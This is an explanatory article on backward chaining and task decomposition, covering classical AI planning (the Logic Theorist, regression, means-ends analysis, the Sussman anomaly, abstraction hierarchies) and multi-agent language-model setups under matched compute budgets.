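# Backward chaining and task decomposition: how they work and whether they improve problem solving

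## Goals, subgoals and plans

Backward chaining and task decomposition are two methods for turning a goal into a plan. In backward chaining, a problem solver starts from the result it wants, asks what would have to be true just before that, and repeats the question until it reaches something it can do now. In task decomposition, the problem solver splits a task into subtasks and combines their results into a solution to the whole task. Programmers have built both methods into AI systems since the 1950s, psychologists have studied them in people, and developers now apply them to language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Backward chaining always yields a decomposition of some kind, because it turns one goal into several smaller ones. But a task can also be decomposed without backward reasoning, as when a publisher divides a long book among three translators.

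### States, actions and search

Suppose an office worker wants to post a letter after work. The letter is addressed but has no stamp. A nearby shop sells stamps, and there is a post box outside the station.

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, set out the usual vocabulary for such problems. A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment. In the letter example, three features are enough to describe it: where the worker is (office, shop, post box or home), whether the letter has a stamp, and whether it is in the box. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *precondition* is what must be true before anyone can take it, and its *effect* is what it changes; everything else stays as it was. To post the letter, the worker must be at the post box with a stamped letter. To buy a stamp and stick it on, the worker must be in the shop with an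 unstamped letter. Walking between any two of the four places has no precondition. The *goal state* describes how things should be at the end, which here means only that the letter is in the box. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal state.

Preconditions and effects are a compact way to describe actions. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a robot that delivers coffee and mail among four locations. Its location and four yes-or-no features give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states, and every further yes-or-no feature doubles that number. A table of every action's outcome in every state soon becomes unmanageable, whereas a list of actions with their preconditions and effects grows slowly.

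Not every goal describes an end state. Poole and Mackworth also distinguish goals that must hold throughout the plan (keep the letter dry), goals that must hold at some point along the way (pass a cash machine), and goals of using as little of a resource as possible (walk no further than necessary). These goals don't give the solver a final condition to reason back from, but they can rule out a plan that reaches the goal state.

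*Search* means trying out possible sequences of actions, usually on paper or in memory, until one of them works. Forward chaining, which reasons from what is given towards the goal, begins at the office. The worker can walk to any of the three other places. From the shop there are four options, since buying a stamp is now possible; from the post box or from home there are only the three walks. That makes 10 sequences of two actions, 32 of three and 104 of four. Exactly one of the 104 gets the letter posted: walk to the shop, buy the stamp, walk to the post box, post the letter. The *branching factor*, the average number of options at each step, is a little over three in this toy problem. (A sensible program would notice that walking to the shop and straight back leads nowhere new, and would drop most of the 104.)

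Backward chaining starts from the goal, which is to have the letter in the post box. Only posting the letter achieves this, and posting requires a stamped letter and a worker at the post box. Each requirement is a *subgoal*, an intermediate state or result that the worker pursues because it helps reach the goal. To get a stamped letter, the worker must buy a stamp, which requires being in the shop. The worker can walk there right away, so this subgoal needs no earlier steps. Getting to the post box takes one more walk, which must come after the shop visit because going to the shop would take the worker away from the post box. The result is the same four-step plan. The worker never considers going home, because it doesn't help achieve the goal or either subgoal.

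Reasoning backward from a goal is much older than computers. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that a doctor takes healing as the given end and looks for the means, then for the means to those means, until he reaches the first cause, which is the last to be discovered. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon used the idea in the Logic Theorist (1956), a program that searches for proofs in elementary logic by working back from the theorem. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students first carried out its instructions by hand, and a computer at the RAND Corporation produced the first machine proof in August 1956, using a revised version. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported that the program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's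 treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. When Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, repaired the original code and ran it, probably for the first time on any machine, it proved 40. HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, lists a preliminary description from 1957 of the program's successor, the General Problem Solver. This took any problem that a user could express as states, actions and preconditions, and it used means-ends analysis, which picks actions that reduce the difference between the present state and the goal. The terminology in the early papers can be confusing because the Logic Theorist's "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" methods both work backward in the modern sense.

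### Where subgoals come from

Subgoals can come from working backward, but often someone already knows a milestone on the way to the solution. Newell and colleagues measured how much one milestone helped the Logic Theorist. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, but found no proof when it had only the axioms. Given the axioms and one earlier theorem, Theorem 2.03, it found a proof in fifteen minutes.

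Standard procedures are another source of subgoals. A recipe or a pilot's checklist is a decomposition that someone has already worked out, and the person following it need not know why the steps come in that order. Sacerdoti (1981) describes two other approaches in *Automatic Problem Solving*, a survey of planning programs. A program can solve a simplified version of the problem and use the steps of that solution as subgoals for the full one. An early version of the General Problem Solver did this for logic proofs by ignoring the connectives and the order of the symbols. A program can also recognise a familiar type of subgoal and apply a specialised method to it. For example, a robot that has to reach a certain room can use a route-finding algorithm on a map of the building.

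If a researcher gives people or programs a good list of subgoals and their performance improves, the experiment shows that good subgoals help, but not that the solvers could have found them by backward chaining or any other method.

Decompositions also differ in how their subtasks depend on each other. In a *sequence*, each subtask starts from the state in which the last one ended, as when someone stamps a letter and then puts it in the post box. Each subtask has to wait for the one before it, and an early mistake carries over into all the later ones.

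*Parallel* subtasks have to be independent, meaning that none needs another's result or undoes what another has achieved. A colleague can look up a missing postcode while the worker is out buying the stamp. For language models, Willison, in *Building effective agents*, gives the example of converting images of many document pages into text at the same time. Subtasks are often only approximately independent. For such cases, Sacerdoti developed the tactic of planning for each part of the goal as though the other parts did not exist, then interleaving the plans so that no action destroys an effect that another plan relies on. Interleaving adds work that should be counted when assessing the split.

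A *hierarchy* splits subtasks into further subtasks. The worker might first settle on "get a stamp, then post the letter" and only afterwards think about which shop and which street. The hierarchical programs that Sacerdoti describes first make a coarse plan, then treat each step as a small planning problem. They start from where the previous step ended and look for a way to bring about the precondition of the next, so several short searches replace one long one. A coarse plan can look workable and still fail in its details, for instance because the shop closes at five, so the program has to check each expansion and sometimes repair the plan. Large projects usually mix all of these forms.

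### Language models, agents and subagents

A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text. It produces the next token (a word or a piece of one), appends it to the text and repeats. Developers use language models to answer questions and choose actions. The *context* is all the text the model is given or has written so far, including instructions, documents and the question. When producing its next output, the model can use only its context and what it learned in training.

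A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Because this reasoning joins the context, later steps can build on earlier results. A user can ask for it with an instruction as simple as "think step by step". A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked. Such a model may already split a task in its chain of thought, so a split imposed by a user or programmer helps only if it adds something to what the model does by itself.

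An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. After each action, such as running a program or opening a web page, the result enters its context and it acts again. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts, with a fresh context, to do a single subtask. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, the AI company Anthropic recommends an arrangement for longer tasks in which the main agent receives only a condensed summary of each subagent's work. This *handoff* keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent must then work without any detail the summary leaves out.

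### What counts as an improvement

"Improves problem solving" can mean that the solver needs less search or computation, gives more correct answers, or completes long tasks more reliably. A method can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search through all possibilities would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The program greatly reduced computation, but it also missed some proofs. Moews and Shrager recount that its designers explained that its methods could never prove Theorem 2.13, one of the 52 theorems, although an exhaustive search eventually would.

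Reliability over a long task differs from accuracy on a single question because errors accumulate. A solver with a 1% *per-step error rate*, the probability that a single step goes wrong, gets 99% of single steps right. But it completes a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. A decomposition that adds a check after each subtask could raise that figure considerably while also increasing the computation per task, so whether it counts as an improvement would depend on whether one measures reliability or computation.

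Comparisons therefore need to account for how much computation each method uses. If five agents answer a question better than one, the reason may be the division of labour, or simply that they did five times as much reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that extra reasoning explains many reported advantages of multi-agent systems. They compare methods under a *matched budget*, which allows each method the same amount of computation. Their experiments use multi-hop questions, which require finding and combining several facts. A single agent uses the whole budget for one chain of thought. In the sequential multi-agent version, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, each of *k* workers receives 1/*k* of the budget and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the parallel version,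 the planner looks for roughly independent subtasks, and the workers again share the budget equally.

When systems are compared on equal budgets, it matters what the budget counts. Tran and Kiela count thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, and leave out prompts and final answers. If five workers each read the same long document, their budget doesn't include the repeated reading. Systems may also use different amounts of the same budget. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the limit, while several agents under the same nominal limit produced more of it. The old programs are hard to compare for similar reasons. The original Logic Theorist found 40 proofs and its successor 38, but this does not show that the original is the better program. Moews and Shrager stopped the original from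 opening new subproblems after 50 attempts at proof by substitution, whereas the designers of the later version seem never to have published its limits on time and memory.

Comparing systems that use different amounts of computation can still be useful in practice. Someone with enough money and time may only want to know which system gives the best answer, and parallel subtasks can finish sooner even when they use more computation in total. But to show that splitting the task itself helps, a comparison has to give the same resources to the solver that doesn't split it.

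## How backward chaining works

A person working backward from a goal, such as posting a letter, can usually see what to ask next, but a computer program needs a fixed procedure. Programmers have written different procedures for reasoning with if-then rules, planning with actions, and eliminating differences between the current state and the goal.

### Reasoning backward over rules

A *rule* links one or more conditions to a conclusion: if all the conditions hold, so does the conclusion. A *fact* holds without any conditions. Suppose a firm has a program that decides who may take its van. The program has two facts about Ana: she is an employee, and she has five years' driving experience. It also has six rules:

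1. If Ana is an approved driver and has insurance, she may take the van.
2. If Ana has passed the van course and is an employee, she is an approved driver.
3. If Ana has five years' driving experience and is an employee, she is an approved driver.
4. If Ana is an employee, she has insurance.
5. If Ana may take the van and has passed the van course, she may train other drivers.
6. If Ana is an employee, she may use the canteen.

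The first five have the same structure as an example in Poole and Mackworth's *Propositional Definite Clauses* (2023).

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Reasoning with Horn Clauses*, describe the usual procedure, which the programming language Prolog also uses. The program keeps a list of subgoals it has yet to establish. It takes the first one and looks for a fact, or the conclusion of a rule, that matches it. If it finds a fact, it crosses the subgoal off. If it finds a rule, it replaces the subgoal with the rule's conditions. When the list is empty, the answer is yes. If nothing matches, the program *backtracks* to the last point where it could have chosen a different rule and tries that rule instead.

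The program starts with one subgoal, that Ana may take the van. Rule 1 replaces it with two subgoals, that Ana is an approved driver and that she has insurance. The program checks approval first. Rule 2 requires her to have passed the van course, but no fact or rule establishes this, so the program backtracks and tries rule 3. Both conditions of rule 3 are facts, so only the insurance subgoal is left. Rule 4 reduces it to Ana being an employee, which is also a fact. The list of subgoals is now empty, so Ana may take the van.

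The possibilities form a tree:

- Ana may take the van, which needs *all of these*:
  - Ana is an approved driver, which needs *any of these*:
    - rule 2, which needs *all of these*: the van course (no match) and being an employee (fact)
    - rule 3, which needs *all of these*: five years' experience (fact) and being an employee (fact)
  - Ana has insurance, which needs rule 4: being an employee (fact)

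The program tried four rules, one of which failed. Forward chaining would go through the rules in order and add the conclusion of each rule whose conditions are already met. On the first pass it checks all six rules and concludes that Ana is an approved driver, has insurance and may use the canteen. The canteen conclusion isn't needed. On the second pass it checks rule 1, which now applies, for a total of seven checks. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of irrelevant rules. If the firm adds a hundred rules about parking and holidays to the end of the list, forward chaining needs 107 checks. Backward chaining still tries four rules, provided the program can look up rules by their conclusions instead of reading through them all.

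The order of the rules, and of the conditions within each rule, also affects how much work the program does. If rule 3 had come before rule 2, the program would never have looked for a van course. If rule 2 had listed employment first, the program would have confirmed that Ana is an employee before finding that the rule did not apply. Poole and Mackworth therefore recommend starting with the condition most likely to fail.

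A "no" from such a program means only that its rules and facts don't establish the conclusion. If someone asks whether Ana is allowed to train other drivers, the answer is no because the program has no record that she took a van course, although she may well have.

The Logic Theorist used much the same scheme to prove theorems. One of its methods for proving a statement B was to find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and make A the new subgoal. In an example from Newell and colleagues, the program had to prove "p implies p". This method led to the subgoal p, which could not be proved because p can stand for any statement, true or false. Later the program found the theorem "p implies (p or p)". That left the subgoal "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof was complete.

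Working backward also narrowed the choice of substitutions. Suppose the program has to derive "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)" by replacing letters. Comparing the first letter of each expression shows that r must replace p, so the program doesn't have to try any other replacement for p.

### Planning backward with actions

Applying a rule never makes a known fact false, but an action can. Stamping a letter, for example, means that there is no longer an unstamped letter. A planner that works backward therefore has to keep track of the whole goal, including the parts that the current action doesn't achieve. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Classical Planning*, a chapter of their standard textbook on AI, give this formula for one step back:

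new goal = (old goal − what the action adds) + the action's preconditions

The planner may take this step, called *regression*, only if the action adds at least part of the old goal and deletes none of it.

The classic test problem is a table with some blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. *State-Space Planning* (Nau, 2004) defines the actions exactly. To put one block on another, the hand must be holding the first block and the second must have a clear top. Afterwards the hand is empty, the first block is on the second and has a clear top, and the second block's top is no longer clear. To pick a block up from the table, the hand must be empty and the block's top must be clear. Afterwards the hand holds the block, which is no longer on the table, and nothing can be stacked on it.

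The planner might choose "put A on B" as the last action. This adds "A on B", which is part of the goal. It deletes "hand holds A" and "B has a clear top", but neither is in the goal, so the action passes the test. The planner removes "A on B" and puts in the two preconditions. The new goal is:

- B on C, hand holds A, B has a clear top.

"Pick A up from the table" adds "hand holds A". It deletes "A on the table", "A has a clear top" and "hand is empty", none of which the new goal mentions. Another step back gives:

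- B on C, B has a clear top, A on the table, A has a clear top, hand is empty.

Everything on this list is true at the start except "B on C". Working back through two more actions, first putting B on C and then picking up B, produces a list that the starting state fully satisfies. In forward order, the plan is to pick up B, put it on C, pick up A and put it on B.

The facts an action makes false (its deletions) matter for the test but don't appear in the formula, because the planner can't infer from them whether those facts were true before the action.

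The test is useful when the parts of a goal must be achieved in a certain order. In Poole and Mackworth's *Regression Planning*, a robot has to bring Sam coffee and end up holding coffee itself. Delivering the coffee can't be the last action because it leaves the robot with none. The robot must finish by picking up another coffee, and regression finds this without working through both orders in full.

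But an action can pass the test and still produce a goal that can't be achieved. In the blocks problem, the planner could have chosen "put B on C" as the last action, since it adds part of the goal and deletes none of it. The new goal would be for A to be on B, the hand to hold B, and C to have a clear top. The hand can never reach this state, because it can only pick up a block with nothing on top. Nothing in the formula shows that the state is impossible, so the planner may spend a long time looking for ways to reach it. Poole and Mackworth note that it is often hard to infer from the definitions of the actions whether a subgoal is achievable. A programmer can help by adding general knowledge, such as that no object is in two places at once.

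Backward planners can also put off decisions. If a package has to reach San Francisco airport, the last action could be to unload it there from some plane. Russell and Norvig's planner doesn't specify the plane until another condition determines it. Nau calls this *lifting*. Without it, the planner would have to consider a separate action for every plane, even though the differences between them don't matter yet.

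### Means-ends analysis

Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes the General Problem Solver, which uses means-ends analysis. The program first picks one difference between the present state and the goal. It then uses a table to select an *operator* (an action or transformation) that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator's preconditions hold, the program applies it and compares the resulting state with the goal. If they don't, meeting them becomes a subgoal, and the program looks for differences between the present state and that subgoal.

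Suppose a traveller at home in Leeds wants to get to a hotel in Lisbon. The most important difference between the traveller's current situation and the goal is the long distance, and flying reduces it. But flying requires being at an airport, so getting to the airport becomes a subgoal. The distance to the airport is short, and a taxi reduces it. The traveller takes the taxi, then the flight, and compares the new situation with the goal. The metro covers the remaining distance from Lisbon airport to the hotel.

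This combines backward and forward reasoning. The traveller reasons backward from an action to its preconditions when choosing a taxi because the flight leaves from an airport. The traveller then reasons forward from a new state when taking the flight and looking at what still separates Lisbon airport from the hotel. The middle of the journey is planned first and the two ends later, whereas pure regression would start with the metro ride and forward search would start with ways of leaving the house.

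Subgoals also allow the traveller to move away from the goal temporarily. Leeds airport is north of the city, and Lisbon is far to the south. A program that accepted only actions that bring the traveller closer to the hotel would reject the taxi, but means-ends analysis allows it because it brings the traveller closer to the airport. The method depends on a good table and a sensible ranking of differences. If the traveller treated an unpacked suitcase as the most important difference, the plan would start with packing, and the clothes might be wrong for the trip.

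Later planners combined forward and backward search in other ways. STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, works backward from the goal but executes an action in its internal model as soon as the action's preconditions hold. As Nau explains, after choosing an action it pursues only that action's preconditions and sets the rest of the goal aside. This makes each subgoal smaller, but the program can later undo something it has already achieved. *Combining Progression and Regression* reports that the PRODIGY planners from Carnegie Mellon University also pair backward chaining with simulated execution, and classes them as forward planners that use backward search to select their actions.

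### Loops and repeated subgoals

Backward chaining can get stuck in a loop. Suppose that, under the van rules, Ana is an approved driver if she has a van permit, and she has a van permit if she is an approved driver. To establish the approval, the program checks for the permit, then for the approval again, and so on forever. It may never reach a third rule that would settle the question immediately. Forward chaining doesn't have this problem, because it adds a conclusion only when the conditions are already known, and it adds each conclusion once. The usual fix is to record the subgoals on the current path and abandon the path if one of them repeats.

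This fix fails if each subgoal differs slightly from the one before. Brachman and Levesque give the example of a rule under which x is less than y if x + 1 is less than y. To determine whether 0 is less than 0, the program checks whether 1 is less than 0, then whether 2 is, and so on forever without repeating a subgoal. For rules that allow such constructions, no procedure can always determine whether a search will end.

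In planning, a loop can be hard to recognise because the original goal may return with extra conditions. In the blocks problem, the planner's first step back produced a goal in which the hand holds A. Regressing that goal over "lift A off B" would give the original goal of A on B and B on C, but would also require A to have a clear top and the hand to be empty. The new goal is harder than the original but not identical to it, so an ordinary check for duplicates misses the loop. Poole and Mackworth's remedy is to drop any subgoal that contains all the conditions of an earlier one on the same path.

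Alcázar, Fernández and Borrajo (2014), in *Analyzing the Impact of Partial States on Duplicate Detection and Collision of Frontiers*, measured how much a more thorough check helps by running a backward planner on 14 types of problem from the 2011 International Planning Competition. Their planner already filled in facts that a partial description implies, which catches many duplicates that look different. Adding a check for descriptions that contain earlier ones raised the number of problems solved in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, from 4 to 11. For most of the other types, the check made little difference or took more time than it saved.

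Even without loops, a program may work out the same subgoal repeatedly. Brachman and Levesque construct a rule base with many levels and two statements at each level, where each statement follows from either of the two statements one level down. To establish a statement at level 20, the program tries both statements at level 19, and for each of them both at level 18, and so on. If neither statement at the bottom is a fact, the program needs about 2^20 steps, or more than a million, to find that the goal fails, although the search contains only 41 different subgoals. A program that stores and reuses the result for each subgoal avoids nearly all of this work. Forward chaining never repeats itself in this way, and on these rules it would stop almost at once because it would have no facts to start from.

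Neither forward nor backward chaining is always better, even with simple rules. Poole and Mackworth note that forward chaining proves each statement only once but proves everything it can, while backward chaining proves only statements relevant to the question but may prove the same one many times.

### Which direction is cheaper

The size of a search usually grows exponentially with its length, and the base is the branching factor, the number of options at each step. If there are ten options at each step forward but only three at each step back, a six-step search covers a million sequences forward and 729 backward. Poole and Mackworth's *Search Refinements* states the general principle that a search should go in the direction with the smaller branching factor.

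Backward search works well when many actions are possible from the starting state but few lead directly to the goal. Russell and Norvig give the example of buying a particular book online. A ten-digit ISBN allows 10 billion possible purchases, and a forward search without guidance would have to try them until it found the right one. A backward search matches the wanted ISBN to the effect of buying a book, so it considers only one purchase.

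One air cargo example has 10 airports, 50 planes and 200 packages, and the goal is to move the 20 packages at one airport to another. The obvious plan is to load all 20 into one plane, fly it to the destination and unload them, which takes 41 steps. An average state has about 2,000 possible actions, so a forward search to that depth has around 2,000^41 nodes. If the planner works backward from the goal, the last action has to be unloading one of the 20 packages at its destination. That makes 20 options for the last step if the planner leaves the choice of plane open.

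Working backward also helps when many starting points share a goal. A program can find the lowest-cost route to one destination from every point on a map by starting at the destination and working outwards. It does this once and stores the costs in a table. In a delivery example from Poole and Mackworth, a robot at point A can reach its goal at a total cost of 14 through B, 14 through C or 11 through D, so it goes to D. The program has to rebuild the table whenever the goal changes, and the table for a large map may not fit in memory.

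Backward search needs a goal that the program can turn into a starting point. A vague goal such as "a good holiday" is not definite enough to reason back from. Even an exact goal can be a problem if the program can only test whether a given state is a solution. In the n-queens puzzle, the task is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. A program can easily check a finished board, but Russell and Norvig point out that it has no easy way to describe all the boards one move short of a solution.

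Other goals are clear but cover many states, and some actions are hard to run in reverse. Both problems arise when a robot plans its movements. A backward planner must find a movement that ends exactly at a given position and speed, which can take a lot of computation, whereas a forward planner can try a movement and see where it ends. In *Backward and bidirectional versions* (2020), LaValle therefore prefers the forward direction when the goal region is large and exact connections are hard to compute.

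Planners for actions like the ones in the blocks problem reason backward over descriptions that can leave some facts open, and there are more such descriptions than states. With ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10 = 1,024 states. But a description can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or not mention it, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 descriptions. A small branching factor helps less if the program can end up searching a much larger space.

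Descriptions that cover many states also make it harder to estimate how far the search still has to go. Such an estimate, called a *heuristic*, lets a program try the most promising options first. According to Russell and Norvig, planning researchers assumed until about 1998 that forward search was too inefficient to be practical. Then they found good heuristics that a program can derive automatically, for instance by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. These made forward search the more common choice, despite its larger branching factor. Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues report in *Revisiting Regression in Planning* (2013) that researchers then largely abandoned backward search. UT Austin's *Forward vs. Backward Search*, by contrast, describes backward reasoning as strongly preferred in many AI problems, because the goal fixes the values of many variables.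 This is a good reason to answer a question about Ana by working backward, but planners with good heuristics can ignore irrelevant actions in other ways.

Alcázar, Fernández and Borrajo found that a forward planner solved 219 competition problems and a backward planner solved 129. The planners also differed in some other settings, so search direction may not explain the whole gap. Results varied widely by domain. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks, the forward planner solved 19 problems and the backward planner solved none. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can't step on painted tiles, the backward planner solved 20 and the forward planner solved 7, perhaps because a robot that plans forward can trap itself behind tiles it has painted. In *Width-Based Backward Search*, Lei and Lipovetzky (2021) tested another family of planners and found that backward search was efficient when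 the goal was a single fact but performed poorly when several facts had to hold together. Their backward planners were not competitive with the forward versions overall, although they sometimes solved different problems.

### Searching from both ends

A program can also search forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time, and stop when the two searches meet. If both directions have branching factor b and the solution has d steps, each search covers about half the distance. This reduces the number of sequences to search from about b^d to about 2 × b^(d/2). With ten options at each step and a six-step solution, that is 2,000 sequences instead of a million.

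The formula assumes that checking whether the searches have met takes almost no computation. In practice the program has to store at least one of the searches and compare new states with it, which can take a lot of memory. The searches may also miss each other, and probably will if each follows one path as deep as it will go. *Breadth-first* search, which examines all paths of one length before moving on to longer ones, guarantees a meeting if there is a solution, but it has to keep many states in memory. Searches that follow a heuristic use less memory, but as LaValle notes in *Bidirectional search* (2020), they can come very close to each other and then fail to connect. If the program needs the shortest plan, it may have to continue after the first meeting, because it could still find a shorter connection.

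In planning, a program can't tell that the forward and backward searches have met just by looking for two identical entries. The forward search produces complete states, such as the exact position of every block, while the backward search produces partial descriptions, such as "B on C, hand is empty". The program therefore has to check whether a state satisfies one of these descriptions.

Alcázar, Fernández and Borrajo built planners that could detect when a forward and a backward search met. When they alternated between the two searches without checking for a meeting, the combined planner solved 228 problems, nine more than forward search alone. With the check, it solved 227, because on one problem it ran out of time while retrieving the matching description. Many of the problems have a large number of solutions, and the two searches tended to head toward different ones. They often met only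 when one of them had nearly solved the problem alone.

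## When subgoals shorten a search and when they conflict

### How much a subgoal can save

Because search costs grow exponentially with the length of the solution, several short searches can be far cheaper than one long one. Suppose a problem has three options at each step (b = 3) and its solution takes twelve steps (d = 12). A blind search, which has no hint about which options are promising, examines about b^d = 3^12 = 531,441 nodes, where each node is one sequence of actions. Now suppose the solver knows a state halfway along the solution. It can search for a six-step route to that state and then for a six-step route from there to the goal. Each search covers 3^6 = 729 nodes, which makes 1,458 in total. With k equal segments, the cost is about k × b^(d/k):

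| Segments | Steps in each | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,458 |
| 3 | 4 | 243 |
| 4 | 3 | 108 |

Knowing a single midpoint removes 99.7% of the work, as much as bidirectional search does in theory. The reduction depends on where the known state lies, because the longest segment accounts for most of the nodes examined. If the state is ten steps from the start and two from the goal, the solver examines 59,049 + 9 = 59,058 nodes, about 40 times as many as with a midpoint.

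The calculation assumes that the subgoal lies on a solution, that the solver knows it without having to work it out, and that nothing undoes it later. A subgoal slightly off the shortest route can still shorten the search. If it turns twelve steps into two segments of seven, the search takes 2 × 3^7 = 4,374 nodes, and the plan is two steps longer than necessary. If no route to the goal passes through the subgoal, the work of reaching it is wasted.

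Usually the solver has several candidate midpoints and can't tell which is right. One six-step search from the start takes 729 nodes and shows which candidates are within reach. The solver then needs another 729 nodes for each candidate it tries. Ten candidates take up to 8,019 nodes in total, a hundred take up to 73,629, and 728 take up to 531,441, the same as the blind search. There are 729 sequences of six actions, so a list of 728 candidates barely narrows down where the midpoint is.

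Longer chains of subgoals can lose their advantage with fewer candidates per subgoal. With four segments and 18 candidates for each of the three subgoals, there are 5,832 possible chains. Testing each chain separately takes 108 nodes, or 629,856 in total, which is more than a search without subgoals. A solver that stores its results needs only one three-step search from the start and one from each of the 54 candidates, or 1,485 nodes. However, it can reuse a result only if the candidate describes a complete state. A subgoal such as "B on C" doesn't specify the other blocks' positions, which can make the next subgoal easy or impossible.

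### Subgoals that undo each other

In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf distinguished three kinds of subgoal sets:

- *Independent* subgoals, such as opening two suitcases with separate combination locks, don't affect each other.
- *Serializable* subgoals have an order in which the solver can always achieve them one after another without violating an earlier one. Someone putting on socks and shoes can do so, provided the socks go on first.
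- *Non-serializable* subgoals have no such order, so the solver may have to undo something it has already achieved.

Independent subgoals shorten a search the most because the solver can also ignore actions that are irrelevant to the current subgoal. Suppose each of two subgoals takes six steps and has three relevant actions. A joint search has six actions to choose from at each of twelve steps, or about 2.2 billion nodes, while two separate searches have 1,458 in total.

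Serializable subgoals help if the solver can find the right order. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) explains that committing to an order greatly speeds up backward search on some problems, but can slow it down when the planner has to try many orders. Ten subgoals have more than 3.6 million possible orders. A good order doesn't guarantee a short plan either. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) describes problems with n serializable subgoals in which the solution length grows exponentially with n.

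Korf's example of non-serializable subgoals was the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube. If the subgoals are to put the pieces in place one at a time, every algorithm he knew of had to disturb pieces that were already correct. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that a search that never undoes a finished subgoal must fail on such tasks, even if every action is reversible. One remedy is the *macro-operator*, a fixed sequence of moves that the solver treats as a single action. It may disturb finished pieces along the way, but it puts them back by the end. Not every problem has the structure this requires, and *Structure and Complexity* reports that testing for it is PSPACE-complete, so no known test is fast in every case.

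Subgoals can conflict in a problem with only three blocks. Gerald Sussman described the problem in his PhD research in the early 1970s, when many planners finished one subgoal before starting on the next. Blocks A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The goal is again to have A on B and B on C. Each move takes one block with a clear top and puts it on the table or on another clear block.

| Move | A on B first | B on C first | Interleaved |
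|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to table | B onto C (done) | C to table |
| 2 | A onto B (done) | B to table (undone) | B onto C |
| 3 | A to table (undone) | C to table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to table (undone) | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

A planner that first puts A on B takes two moves, but then B can't go onto C because A is on top of it. A planner that first puts B on C takes one move, but this buries A under two blocks. In both cases, a planner that can't undo finished subgoals is stuck. One that can undo and redo them needs five moves in total in the first case and seven in the second. An interleaved plan takes only three. It clears A as a step toward putting A on B, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

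Achieving B on C first would work if the planner moved C to the table beforehand, but the subgoal "B on C" doesn't require that move. The tutorial *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two subgoals *trivially serializable* if a planner can extend every plan for one into a plan for both. This depends on how the planner builds its plans. If it can only add moves at the end, it can't extend the plan "put B on C" without undoing it. If it can also insert moves earlier, it adds "C to table" before and "A onto B" after. Flexible plans take more work to handle, so the tutorial recommends committing as firmly as possible while keeping most problems trivially serializable. Regression also avoids the problem because it keeps track of the whole goal at every step back.

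### Abstraction that backfires

The hierarchical programs Sacerdoti describes make a coarse plan first and fill in the details later. An *abstraction hierarchy* ranks facts by importance to determine which ones the programs leave out at each stage. Craig Knoblock showed that planning this way could shrink a search from exponential to linear size under ideal conditions, as Bäckström and Jonsson recount in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (1995). One condition is that the planner can always fill in the details of an abstract plan without going back to choose another.

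Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang found that without this guarantee, the search stays small if abstract plans can nearly always or almost never be expanded into working detailed plans. Between these extremes the search grows considerably, and the planner may search somewhat more than it would without abstraction if it has to redo most of its search at the most detailed level.

Bäckström and Jonsson found a much worse case, in which the planner can fill in every abstract plan but still produces a solution exponentially longer than necessary. Their problem amounts to a stack of switch pairs. All the switches are initially off, and the goal is to turn on the top pair. The bottom two switches can be flipped at any time. In every other pair, the left switch can be flipped only while both switches in the pair below are off, and the right switch only while both are on.

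With two pairs, the shortest plan takes four moves: turn on the top left switch while the bottom pair is off, turn on both bottom switches, and then turn on the top right switch. If the hierarchy ranks each right switch above the left one, the planner starts its plan with the top right switch and then adds the top left. When it fills in the details, it has to turn the bottom pair on for the right switch and off again for the left, which makes six moves.

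Each additional pair of switches widens the gap between the two rankings. Let L(n) be the length of the plan for n switches. With the good ranking, the planner sets the pair below once, so L(n) = L(n − 2) + 2, which equals n. With the bad ranking, it sets that pair twice, so L(n) = 2 × L(n − 2) + 2, which equals 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2. For 20 switches, the plan has 20 moves with the good ranking and 2,046 with the bad one. For 40 switches, it has 40 moves with the good ranking and more than two million with the bad one.

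Alpine, Knoblock's program for building hierarchies, can produce either ranking because it has no basis for choosing between them. Bacchus and Yang's improved version estimates the probability that the planner can fill in an abstract plan, but here that probability is 1 for both rankings. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing the best of the hierarchies Alpine can generate is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. A planner without a hierarchy solves the switch problem in polynomial time if it tries reusing actions already in its plan before adding new ones.

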